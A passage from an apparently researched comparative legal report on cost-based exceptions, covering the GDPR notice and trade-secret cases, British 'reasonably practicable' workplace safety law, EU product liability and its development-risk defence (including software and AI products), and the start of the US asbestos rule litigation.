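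That left about 5.3 million people whose data came only from public sources and who had received no notice. For them Experian had to rely on disproportionate effort, and it lost for much the same reason as Bisnode. The tribunal held that the exception is narrow and that considerable expense is not enough to qualify for it. It reasoned that Experian should have paid for the notices as a routine expense over time, and could have chosen not to use the data if that cost too much.

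The expense of notifying the 5.3 million people had not excused Experian's breach, but the tribunal considered it again when deciding the remedy. The tribunal can replace the ICO's choice of remedy with its own. It weighed the benefit of notifying these people now against the expense of doing it all at once. It also found that the worst likely result of the processing was an advertising leaflet, and that most people would throw the notice away or find it confusing. It therefore decided that an order to notify them would be disproportionate.

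Under this reasoning, a company that delays its notices gains a stronger argument against having to pay for them all at once, because the total cost grows. The tribunal recognised that Experian had saved money by breaking the law, but gave more weight to the other factors. Its conclusions don't include the cost of notifying the 5.3 million people. Experian's own estimates imply a cost per person that would bring the total to roughly £2 million to £4 million, plus the work of identifying those people in the database.

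The tribunal's substitute order required Experian to set up a system for notifying people whose data it takes from public registers. The order also required Experian to notify, within a further twelve months, everyone in that group it had identified by the system's due date. This second requirement is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's reasoning about the 5.3 million people.

The ICO appealed, mainly about the people the tribunal considered already informed, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024). It could correct only errors of law and found none, although it described the earlier decision as "neither well-structured nor well-reasoned". Experian did not challenge the finding against it on the 5.3 million, so the Upper Tribunal did not rule on what counts as disproportionate effort. It held that whether a person already has the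 information is a question of fact and degree, and that somebody can have a notice without reading it. It also listed the company's costs among the factors that determine how much openness the GDPR's general principle of transparency requires beyond Article 14's fixed list. Cost therefore counts under the general principle, even though it had not brought Experian within the disproportionate effort exception.

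Weak evidence undermined the ICO's case. Its main witness admitted in cross-examination that his written evidence on the distress people would feel was "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse". Its economist had not prepared an impact assessment. The ICO had also helped develop the shared notice and had considered it a good one.

DecisionMarketing's *ICO left with egg on its face as Experian sees off appeal* recalls that the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, had called the first ruling "a reading down of the importance of transparency". It also quotes the marketing industry's trade body, which supported the tribunal, arguing that more relevant offers are unlikely to distress anyone. Barristers writing in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* did not dispute the tribunals' technical reading of the law, but thought the outcome "a pretty long way from the spirit of transparency".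 Usage figures give this view some support. Only about 130,000 internet addresses had visited the portal since April 2018, although Experian's website received some 7 million visits a month. The tribunal attributed the low use to people's general lack of interest in privacy notices.

### Why the results differed

| | Bisnode | Experian |
|---|---|---|
| People without a notice | About 6 million | 5.3 million |
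| Claimed cost of notifying | About €8 million in postage | £16.9 million to £37.7 million for all 51 million people |
| Did cost bring the company within the exception? | No | No |
| Did cost affect the order? | No | Yes |
| Result | Must notify active and suspended traders; authority must reconsider the rest and the fine | Must notify people from public registers in future; no fine |

Courts in both countries refused to treat high costs as a disproportionate effort, so the cases differ mostly for reasons outside the exception. Bisnode's website notice reached only people who happened to look for it, whereas Experian could point to links in documents that lenders and websites had already given people.

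The judges also viewed harm differently. The Polish judges treated the lack of information as harm in itself. British law requires the ICO to consider whether the breach has caused or is likely to cause damage or distress before it issues this kind of order, and the First-tier Tribunal thought neither was likely. The tribunal could also redo the regulator's balancing exercise, while the Warsaw court reviewed whether the decision was lawful and sent the unresolved parts back to the authority.

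### Explaining a credit score without revealing the formula

The leading case on trade secrets involved an Austrian company called Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. According to recital 63, this right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not mean refusing the person all information.

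A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority and eventually obtained a court ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation. The City of Vienna had to enforce the ruling, but the company offered only limited explanations, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her.

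In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because hardly anyone could understand it, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company might explain, for instance, that a longer history at the same address would have raised her score above the operator's threshold. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

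This removes much of the conflict with trade secrecy, because a company can usually explain a result without publishing its model. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises businesses to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

If the company believes that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning one closed to the public and, as far as necessary, to the other side. The CJEU held that a member state cannot replace this case-by-case balancing with a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where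 it would endanger a trade secret.

Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* predicts that the ruling will significantly affect organisations that use AI to make automated decisions about people. A business may reasonably worry about sending its most valuable method to a public body each time a customer disputes a score. Customers also have grounds for complaint, because CK cannot argue effectively about how to weigh a secret she is not allowed to see, and she depends on officials to notice if the explanation does not match the model.

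### What each exception changed and what it took to prove

A company that proves disproportionate effort no longer has to notify each person and can publish the information instead. Neither Bisnode nor Experian achieved this for people it could readily contact. A trade secret leaves the duty to explain in place and changes who sees the protected details. The authority or court sees them all, and the customer sees as much as the balancing allows. (Laws on frontier AI often let the developer redact the published document itself.)

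A company has to prove that either exception applies, just as it has to prove that its security was adequate under the ruling on the hacked Bulgarian tax agency. Cost estimates did little to show disproportionate effort. The evidence that mattered was whether the company could reach each group of people, and Bisnode had some success only with the former traders, whose addresses might have been out of date. Experian's cost estimates helped only with the remedy, alongside evidence that the processing did little harm.

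A company that claims a trade secret has to disclose it to the authority. This should discourage companies from claiming secrecy for an ordinary scoring method, if the authority has staff who can tell that the method is ordinary.

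## Safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" in British law

The judges in the Bisnode and Experian cases rejected high cost as an excuse for not informing people, and did not have to say what cost would have been high enough. British workplace safety law openly takes cost into account, and allows an employer to refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the resulting reduction in risk.

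The main statute is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects other people whom the business may affect, such as visitors and passers-by. Section 6 applies to those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work, even if they do not employ the people who use them. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that an article is safe while somebody sets, uses, cleans or maintains it. They must also arrange any necessary testing and give users adequate information. Designers and manufacturers must do the research needed to discover the risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or reduce them.

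Breaching these duties is a crime. In *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, Elliott and Appleby partly credit the Act for a fall in deaths at work from more than 650 a year to below 200, but say other social and economic trends may also have contributed.

### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Engineers usually call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats as equivalent to the statutory phrase.

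As a formula, an employer may refuse a measure only if:

cost of the measure > disproportion factor × value of the risk removed

The British test requires a safety measure unless its cost exceeds its benefit by more than a factor that is higher than 1 and rises with the danger. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set the factor at 1, so a measure costing slightly more than it saves would fail. The judges in *Edwards* said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, still quotes that passage to its members in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

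The courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and HSE has declined to write a formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. On those figures, a cost can be up to 3 times the safety benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones before it is grossly disproportionate.

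A draft HSE checklist, which the association published as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), works through an example. A chemical plant with 25 years of life left has a process that could explode, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each year. The analyst multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, then by the yearly probability and the number of years:

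| Harm | Number of people | Value of preventing one case | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Because the consequences are so severe, the checklist applies a factor of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. The checklist's values are old. At the £2,264,000 per death in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, the deaths alone would count for £11,320, which supports spending about £113,000 with the same factor.

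Even so, the sum looks small for an accident that would kill 20 people, and it depends almost entirely on the estimated probability. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be £820,000. Nobody can directly measure how often a very rare accident happens, and the checklist allows for some inputs being uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor, such as a quotation of £150,000 at this plant, is not compelling evidence in its favour.

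The checklist also limits what a company may count as cost. Installation, training and maintenance qualify, but "gold plating" does not, and the company must subtract any savings, such as avoided damage to the plant. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform is not lost production, because the company can extract it later. The British government has told the Court of Justice that the employer's own financial position is irrelevant too. That differs from data protection law, in which the ICO expected more of Capita because of its size and resources. (EU medical device law goes further and bars cost arguments altogether.)

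### Good practice comes before arithmetic

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with good practice rather than weighing risk against sacrifice. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, trade associations, unions and others. A company that wants to do something different must show that its method is at least as effective, and it may not use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than the standard requires. Where no good practice exists, as with some new technologies, the company has to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles, with a presumption that it will adopt any further measure that reduces the risk.

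Good practice is usually less demanding than the state of the art. HSE accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though a partial upgrade may be. It also tells its staff not to enforce a stricter standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. HSE lets a company relax a standard it set for itself, as long as the company still does what the law requires. The ICO, by contrast, used Capita's ambitious internal target against it.

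### What the accused has to prove

Section 40 of the Act puts the burden of proving this defence on the accused, so in *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide how much the prosecution must prove first. A worker had died when his dumper truck overturned, and a jury had convicted two companies and a director. Their barrister, Richard Lissack, argued that the presumption of innocence required the prosecution to identify the specific acts and omissions that breached the duty. According to the health and safety magazine SHP, he said the defendants could not otherwise defend themselves against the allegations.

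The Lords rejected this argument. Sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result, so the prosecution need only prove that the employer did not achieve it. The employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, said that when somebody has been injured at work, "the facts will speak for themselves". When nobody has been hurt, the prosecution will usually have to identify the risk and explain how it arose. The legal blog post *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes a passage in which Lord Hope relies on an earlier ruling that no rule of thumb decides when a law may depart from the presumption of innocence. The answer depends on the provision and the facts.

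The employer knows best which precautions it considered, but Lissack's objection still has some force. If the prosecution doesn't identify a particular failing, the employer has to defend its whole system and may not know which missing measure will concern the jury.

The Court of Appeal considered an accident at an electric gate in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160 mm gap beside the gate and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gap narrowed as the gate opened, crushing him. EGS, a small company, had installed the electrical parts. An industry witness said that placing the button there was common practice, and an HSE inspector agreed that no standard forbade it. The trial judge stopped the main charge because he thought EGS could not have foreseen the risk.

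The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and allowed the trial to resume. The prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, and the child's death was enough to give the company a case to answer. Whether anyone could have foreseen the accident might matter later, as part of the company's defence. The judges also doubted that the common practice extended to gates with a gap large enough for a child.

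This approach has limits. The Court of Appeal had earlier quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil lost his footing on a playground step, because the school had not exposed the child to a real risk. Manufacturers and suppliers also get more protection than employers because, as Lord Hope pointed out, sections 4 to 6 list more particular measures, so the prosecution must specify how the defendant fell short. A machine maker charged under section 6 must still prove any defence that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

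The qualifier seems to help employers very little once a case reaches court. *The Oracle has spoken* (Stewart, 2007), an article for Scottish solicitors, called the defence under section 2 "hardly ever effective". This is a lawyer's impression, not a count of verdicts, and it leaves out the cases that inspectors never bring because they accept that a precaution would cost too much. People inside HSE told Stewart that these everyday decisions were why the government fought so hard to keep the qualifier when the European Commission challenged it.

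### The European Commission's challenge

An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to keep their staff safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", without the British qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable". Member states may limit an employer's responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided with all due care. The Commission first complained about the British wording in 1997 and sued the United Kingdom in 2005.

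The Commission argued that the qualifier let employers escape responsibility for an accident by proving that prevention would have cost too much. It accepted that no workplace is free of risk, but argued that an employer must remain responsible if an accident happens. The directive's preamble states that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The Commission also relied on the drafting history. Some older directives had contained the "reasonably practicable" wording, and the member states had rejected a British and Irish request to include it in this one.

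The UK replied that the directive requires a safe workplace, not a guarantee against accidents, and lets each state choose the form of liability. It argued that the principle of proportionality limits even a duty written in absolute terms. It described the defence in its own law as narrow, since an employer had to show gross disproportion, and argued that the threat of prosecution deters employers more than damages, which their insurers can pay. It also cited its low accident rate.

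The European Court of Justice dismissed the action in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). On liability after an accident, it found nothing in the directive that made employers responsible without fault. The rejected British and Irish request did not prove otherwise, because it was meant to solve a problem for common-law courts, which would read an absolute duty literally. The Court of Appeal had read the Post Office's duty that way in the bicycle case. On preventing accidents, the Commission had never explained what the duty required beyond paying for accidents and taking the specific measures listed elsewhere in the directive, so the Court could not tell whether the British qualifier took anything away from it. The Commission had therefore not met its burden of proving an infringement.

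The Court therefore never held that a test of gross disproportion satisfies the directive. Stewart complained of "more than usually Delphic obscurity" and thought the ruling settled the defence to criminal charges under the Act but left other questions open. Many British regulations that implemented European directives also contained the phrase "reasonably practicable" where the directive did not. Employees could still argue that courts should read the phrase in those regulations as a narrow exception for events outside the employer's control. Ireland had already moved in that direction in 2005, when it kept the phrase but redefined it to match the directive's exceptions.

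Stewart put much of the blame on the Commission, which could not contest what the British government told the Court about British law. He thought the Commission should have waited for a real dispute between an employer and a worker, in which lawyers on both sides would have known the national case law.

### Relying on an official code: Baker v Quantum

An employer that follows official guidance usually has a good defence to a claim that it should have done more, but guidance can fall behind the evidence. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned a 1972 government code of practice that recommended limiting workers' average noise exposure to 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The code included a warning that this limit would not remove all risk of hearing loss, because some people are more susceptible than others.

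Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she was exposed to about 85 decibels, which carries roughly a third of the sound energy of 90 decibels, and she suffered slight hearing loss. She sued in negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". From 1976, employers could use tables in a British Standard to estimate the risk below 90 decibels. In 1982 the European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels but withdrew the draft two years later. A weaker directive followed in 1986, and the British regulations implementing it took effect in 1990.

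The trial judge dismissed Mrs Baker's claim because a reasonable employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the statute, holding that a workplace that damages somebody's hearing is not safe, whatever employers thought at the time. It also held that an average employer could have assessed the risk once the British Standard appeared. It made the employer liable from January 1978, which allowed time to provide ear protection, and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000.

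The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, wrote that "there is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety" and that judges must apply the knowledge and standards of the time. Engineers had testified that they and the factory inspectors all worked to 90 decibels. The 1982 draft was only a proposal. The British Standard left the choice of limit to the code, and its tables showed the risk falling gradually, with no obvious cutoff. For people of 60 who had worked in noise for 40 years, the additional risk of a given degree of hearing loss was 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. A court that treated every statistical risk as unsafe would have had to condemn nearly everyone who followed the code.

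Following accepted practice does not protect an employer if the practice is "clearly bad", or if the employer has "greater than average knowledge of the risks". The trial judge applied the knowledge exception to two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, whose managers understood the danger below 90 decibels by early 1983. He allowed them two years to act, so they could have been liable from 1985. Courtaulds' lobbying against the 1982 draft became evidence of what it knew, because the Court of Appeal observed that the company had opposed the draft because of its cost, not because it thought the risk minimal.

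Lord Mance thought this unfair because, in his view, the two companies had no special information and were being penalised for taking published facts more seriously than their competitors did. But he did not have a majority on this point, and the trial judge's treatment of the companies stood. A company that studies a hazard closely may therefore lose the protection of an official code sooner than one that does not, which could matter to AI developers that rely on the EU's Code of Practice.

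Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented and would have upheld Mrs Baker's award. They considered workplace safety an objective question that did not depend on what employers could foresee. The disagreement affects the burden of proof, because an employee must prove that the workplace was unsafe, while the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to make it safe. On the dissenters' reading, Mrs Baker's injury was strong evidence that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer would have had to justify its reliance on the code. The majority considered the standards of the time when deciding whether the workplace was unsafe, so an employee in her position has to show that it was unsafe despite the code before the employer has to prove anything.

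## Product liability and the state of scientific knowledge

Mrs Baker's employer won because a reasonable employer of the time could rely on the official noise code. But under EU law on defective products, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution and followed industry practice. It can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

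### Liability without fault

Under the EU's first product liability directive, adopted in 1985, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect given all the circumstances, including when it reached the market.

The development-risk defence has the same aim as an innovation clause, although its text does not mention innovation. Supporters, including the British government, feared that companies would hold back new products, above all medicines, if they had to insure against dangers nobody could foresee. Critics replied that the defence left injured people to bear the losses from those dangers. It might even have protected the maker of thalidomide, the drug whose harm to unborn children had prompted calls for strict liability.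 The directive's preamble describes the compromise as a "fair apportionment of risk", and member states could exclude the defence.

### The most advanced accessible knowledge

Britain implemented the directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but with longer wording for the defence. The manufacturer had to show that, given the state of knowledge, "a producer of products of the same description" could not be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission thought this would excuse any manufacturer that took its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability back into liability for negligence. It had six complaints about the Act, dropped five, and sued over this one in 1995.

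In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 29 May 1997), the European Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not on the practices and safety standards of one industry. If chemists working on medical tubing had already published the finding that a plastic was toxic, a toy maker therefore cannot rely on the defence by showing that no other toy maker knew. What the particular manufacturer knew is also irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed. The manufacturer has to prove the defence.

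The Court counted only knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation. It did not define "accessible" and left national courts to resolve difficulties in interpreting it. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, had suggested looking at how information actually circulates. He contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the second. The Court did not repeat the example, and its judgment leaves some doubt about which side has to prove that the knowledge was accessible. Journals are now online and machine translation is nearly free, so under Tesauro's approach the accessibility requirement probably protects manufacturers much less than it did in 1997.

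Britain still won the case. The Commission had to prove that the Act conflicted with the directive, and it could not cite a British judgment that had interpreted the defence too broadly. The Act put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, placed no restriction on the knowledge a court could consider, and required judges to interpret it in line with the directive. The Commission's later case against the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" also failed because the Commission had not met its burden of proof.

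### A safer design and its cost

The defence matters only if a product is defective, and deciding whether a design is defective can involve cost. The leading German case began on 24 April 2003, when two side airbags in a BMW went off without a collision. The driver claimed that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved edge of the road, and that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and caused a stroke.

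An appeal court in Jena dismissed his claim. An expert had explained that heavy blows to the underside of the car caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. Ultrasonic sensors around the car could have checked whether it had touched an object before the airbags fired, but the court considered them expensive and beyond the state of the art.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned that judgment on 16 June 2009 in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags*. It held that a manufacturer must adopt every safety measure that is objectively necessary and reasonable.

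A safety measure is necessary if the latest science and technology make it possible when the product goes on the market and it seems suitable and sufficient to prevent the harm. Following industry custom is not enough, because an industry's precautions can lag behind technical progress. But a safer alternative must be ready for series production, so the manufacturer need not use a design that exists only on paper or is still undergoing trials. In practice this is close to the middle level of the German hierarchy of benchmarks, although the judges used the name of the highest level.

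Whether a measure is reasonable depends first on the danger, and a manufacturer has to do more to prevent death or serious injury than damage to property. The court then considers production costs, consumers' habits, the sales prospects of the altered product and the ratio of cost to benefit. The judges compared this approach with the American risk-utility test, which juries have applied to table saws. They did not require a gross disproportion between cost and risk, as British workplace law does.

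If no safer design is possible, the manufacturer must weigh the risk against the product's usefulness and decide whether to sell it. If it sells the product, it must warn users of dangers that are not common knowledge. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to trigger that duty.

The Jena court had confused these steps. Sensors that a manufacturer could fit were by definition within the state of science and technology, so the court had probably mistaken industry custom for the legal benchmark. If it meant that the sensors were too expensive, it needed findings on cost, which it had not made. The Federal Court sent the case back without deciding whether BMW should have fitted them.

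BMW also relied on the development-risk defence to explain why it had given no warning. On 3 August 2000, about five months after the car's first registration, it received a federal road research institute's analysis of 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults. The judges replied that the defence depended on whether the knowledge was objectively accessible when the car went on the market, not on when BMW received the report.

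BMW also knew of the general danger. It had recalled the previous model in May 1999 after side airbags misfired in Mexico and the United States, and had since installed new software that it believed had solved the problem. That mistaken belief does not support the defence, which fails if the manufacturer could have recognised the risk that goes with its design, even if it could not have recognised the exact fault that later caused an accident.

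### One success and one failure

Nobody has a complete count of how often the defence has succeeded, partly because the 1985 directive did not oblige member states to publish judgments. In *Scholten v Sanquin*, one of the few known successes, an Amsterdam court ruled in February 1999 on the case of a patient who had caught HIV from donated blood. It found the blood defective because the public could expect it to be free of the virus, but accepted that the blood bank could not have detected the infection in that donation.

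Two years later the defence failed in London, where 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products had sued the blood authorities. For most of the period, doctors knew that transfusions carried a risk of infection, but the authorities could not avoid it because scientists had not yet discovered the virus or, later, had no test for it. The authorities also pointed out that they had to supply blood to hospitals.

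In the High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), Mr Justice Burton held that the defence ends once accessible information has revealed the general risk, even if nobody can tell which bag of blood is infected. Until then, a faulty item might qualify. In his view, producers who keep supplying a product with a known risk should accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or otherwise. He also found that, if detection in individual donations was relevant, the authorities could have discovered the infection in them from 1 March 1990. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* describes the judgment as the first major British decision on strict liability.

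The two blood cases differ mainly in what counts as "the defect". The Amsterdam court took it to be the virus in one donation, while the London court took it to be the general risk that some donations carried a virus. German judges take the London view. In a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that broke (published in English by the University of Texas School of Law), the Federal Court of Justice held that the defence would not apply even if the cause was a hairline crack that no available technique could detect. On this reading, the defence covers only kinds of danger that nobody has recognised yet, which probably explains much of its poor record.

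The London judge went further than the German ones on cost. He held that the difficulty and expense of precautions and the product's benefit to society were all irrelevant to whether it was defective. English judges declined to follow him on this in two hip implant cases, in 2016 and 2018. His reading makes claims simpler, because the parties do not have to argue about what the producer could have done. But it is hard to defend for design defects, since nearly every product could be made safer at some price.

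### Software and the period of control

The EU has replaced the 1985 rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the 1985 directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction in the EU's official journal, changed the date in May. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will apply both for years.

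The new definition of "product" covers software, including apps and AI systems, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants can also recover for the loss or corruption of private data and for medically recognised psychological harm.

The defence remains, with a change that matters most for software. Under the 1985 wording, a court looked at the state of knowledge when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new wording adds "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

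Suppose a company sells a baby monitor in January 2027 and can still update its software afterwards. In 2029 researchers publish a way to detect a fault that silences the alarm, and in 2030 a child is hurt because of the fault. Under the old wording, the company could rely on what was scientifically known in January 2027, but under the new wording it will probably have to show that the fault was still undiscoverable in 2030.

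The new directive joins the two dates with "or", which a manufacturer could read as a choice. That reading is probably wrong, because it would leave the addition of the period of control with almost no effect, and a recital refers only to that period. The same recital adopts the Court's 1997 benchmark of the most advanced accessible knowledge.

Under the change, the institute's report would have counted against BMW's defence if the company could still update the driver's car. BMW had already used new software to deal with misfiring airbags in its 1999 recall, and it received the report more than two and a half years before the accident.

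Normally a company is not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence no longer applies if the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within the manufacturer's control. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version or update exists.

### Easier proof for the injured person

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If the claim is plausible, however, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be "necessary and proportionate", and the court has to protect trade secrets, much as it would for a credit-scoring formula. The directive also lists facts from which a court must presume part of the case:

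| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
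| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case about complex software, though, the last presumption can help the injured person when it is difficult to find out what went wrong, while the development-risk defence requires the manufacturer to prove that nobody could have found the defect. Disclosure may make this harder to prove, since internal test reports can show that the manufacturer's own engineers had noticed the problem.

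Members of the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether the EU should also revive separate liability rules for AI, continuing the argument about innovation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Green member's remark that nobody praises a phone charger for being innovative when it blows up at home.

### National exceptions and late laws

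The new directive mostly forbids member states to go above or below its level of protection, but they may still exclude the development-risk defence. A state that already does so can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the 1985 directive, Spain did so for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body.

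A state that wants a new exclusion must meet more conditions. It must limit the rule to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest, and show that it is suitable and goes no further than necessary, the first two steps of the principle of proportionality. It must then normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government would therefore have to justify excluding the defence for self-driving software, for example, before doing so, but would not have to justify keeping it.

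Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government proposed a complete rewrite of the country's 1989 Product Liability Act, according to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the vote, and the house passed the law that week, according to the governing coalition's statement *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). By 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, had reported on a German technology site that app makers would soon be liable.

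Austria is late in implementing the directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Januschewsky, who writes about digital tools for small businesses, considers the new rules more important than the AI Act for small firms that build software. A late law would leave Austrian claimants worse off, because a directive alone does not impose duties on private companies. Someone injured by a faulty app would have to persuade an Austrian court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

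## US product rules that had to be the least burdensome: asbestos and table saws

Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer that relies on the state of scientific knowledge has to prove that nobody could have found the defect. Two American statutes put the main burden on the regulator instead. The Toxic Substances Control Act covers industrial chemicals, and the Consumer Product Safety Act covers goods such as saws and window blinds. An agency that wanted to restrict a dangerous product under either law had to show that no lighter rule would do, and the companies it wanted to regulate could ask a court to check. (Congress later gave a similar instruction to the agency that regulates medical devices.)

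### An innovation clause and a least burdensome requirement

The *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) has an innovation clause in its opening statement of policy. Under section 2(b)(3), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should use its authority so as "not to impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". The same sentence makes this secondary to the Act's main purpose of ensuring that innovation and trade in chemicals do not create an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

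The least burdensome requirement was in section 6(a), which gave the EPA its power to act. If the EPA had a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical presented an unreasonable risk, it had to issue a rule "to protect adequately against such risk using the least burdensome requirements". The section listed seven kinds of requirement. The first was a total ban, and the last was an order to notify the public and to replace or buy back the product. The others included warning labels, record-keeping and limits on how businesses use or dispose of the chemical.

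### Ten years of evidence against asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral. Breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA started work on a rule in 1979. After its expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in later years were given less weight.

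Manufacturers and trade associations challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court presumed the rule was valid, so the challengers had to show what was wrong with it. But Congress had chosen a stricter standard of review for this Act than courts usually apply to such rules. The EPA needed "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate after considering all the contrary evidence in the record. The court added that the EPA's burden was heaviest for a ban, because a ban was the most burdensome option on the list.

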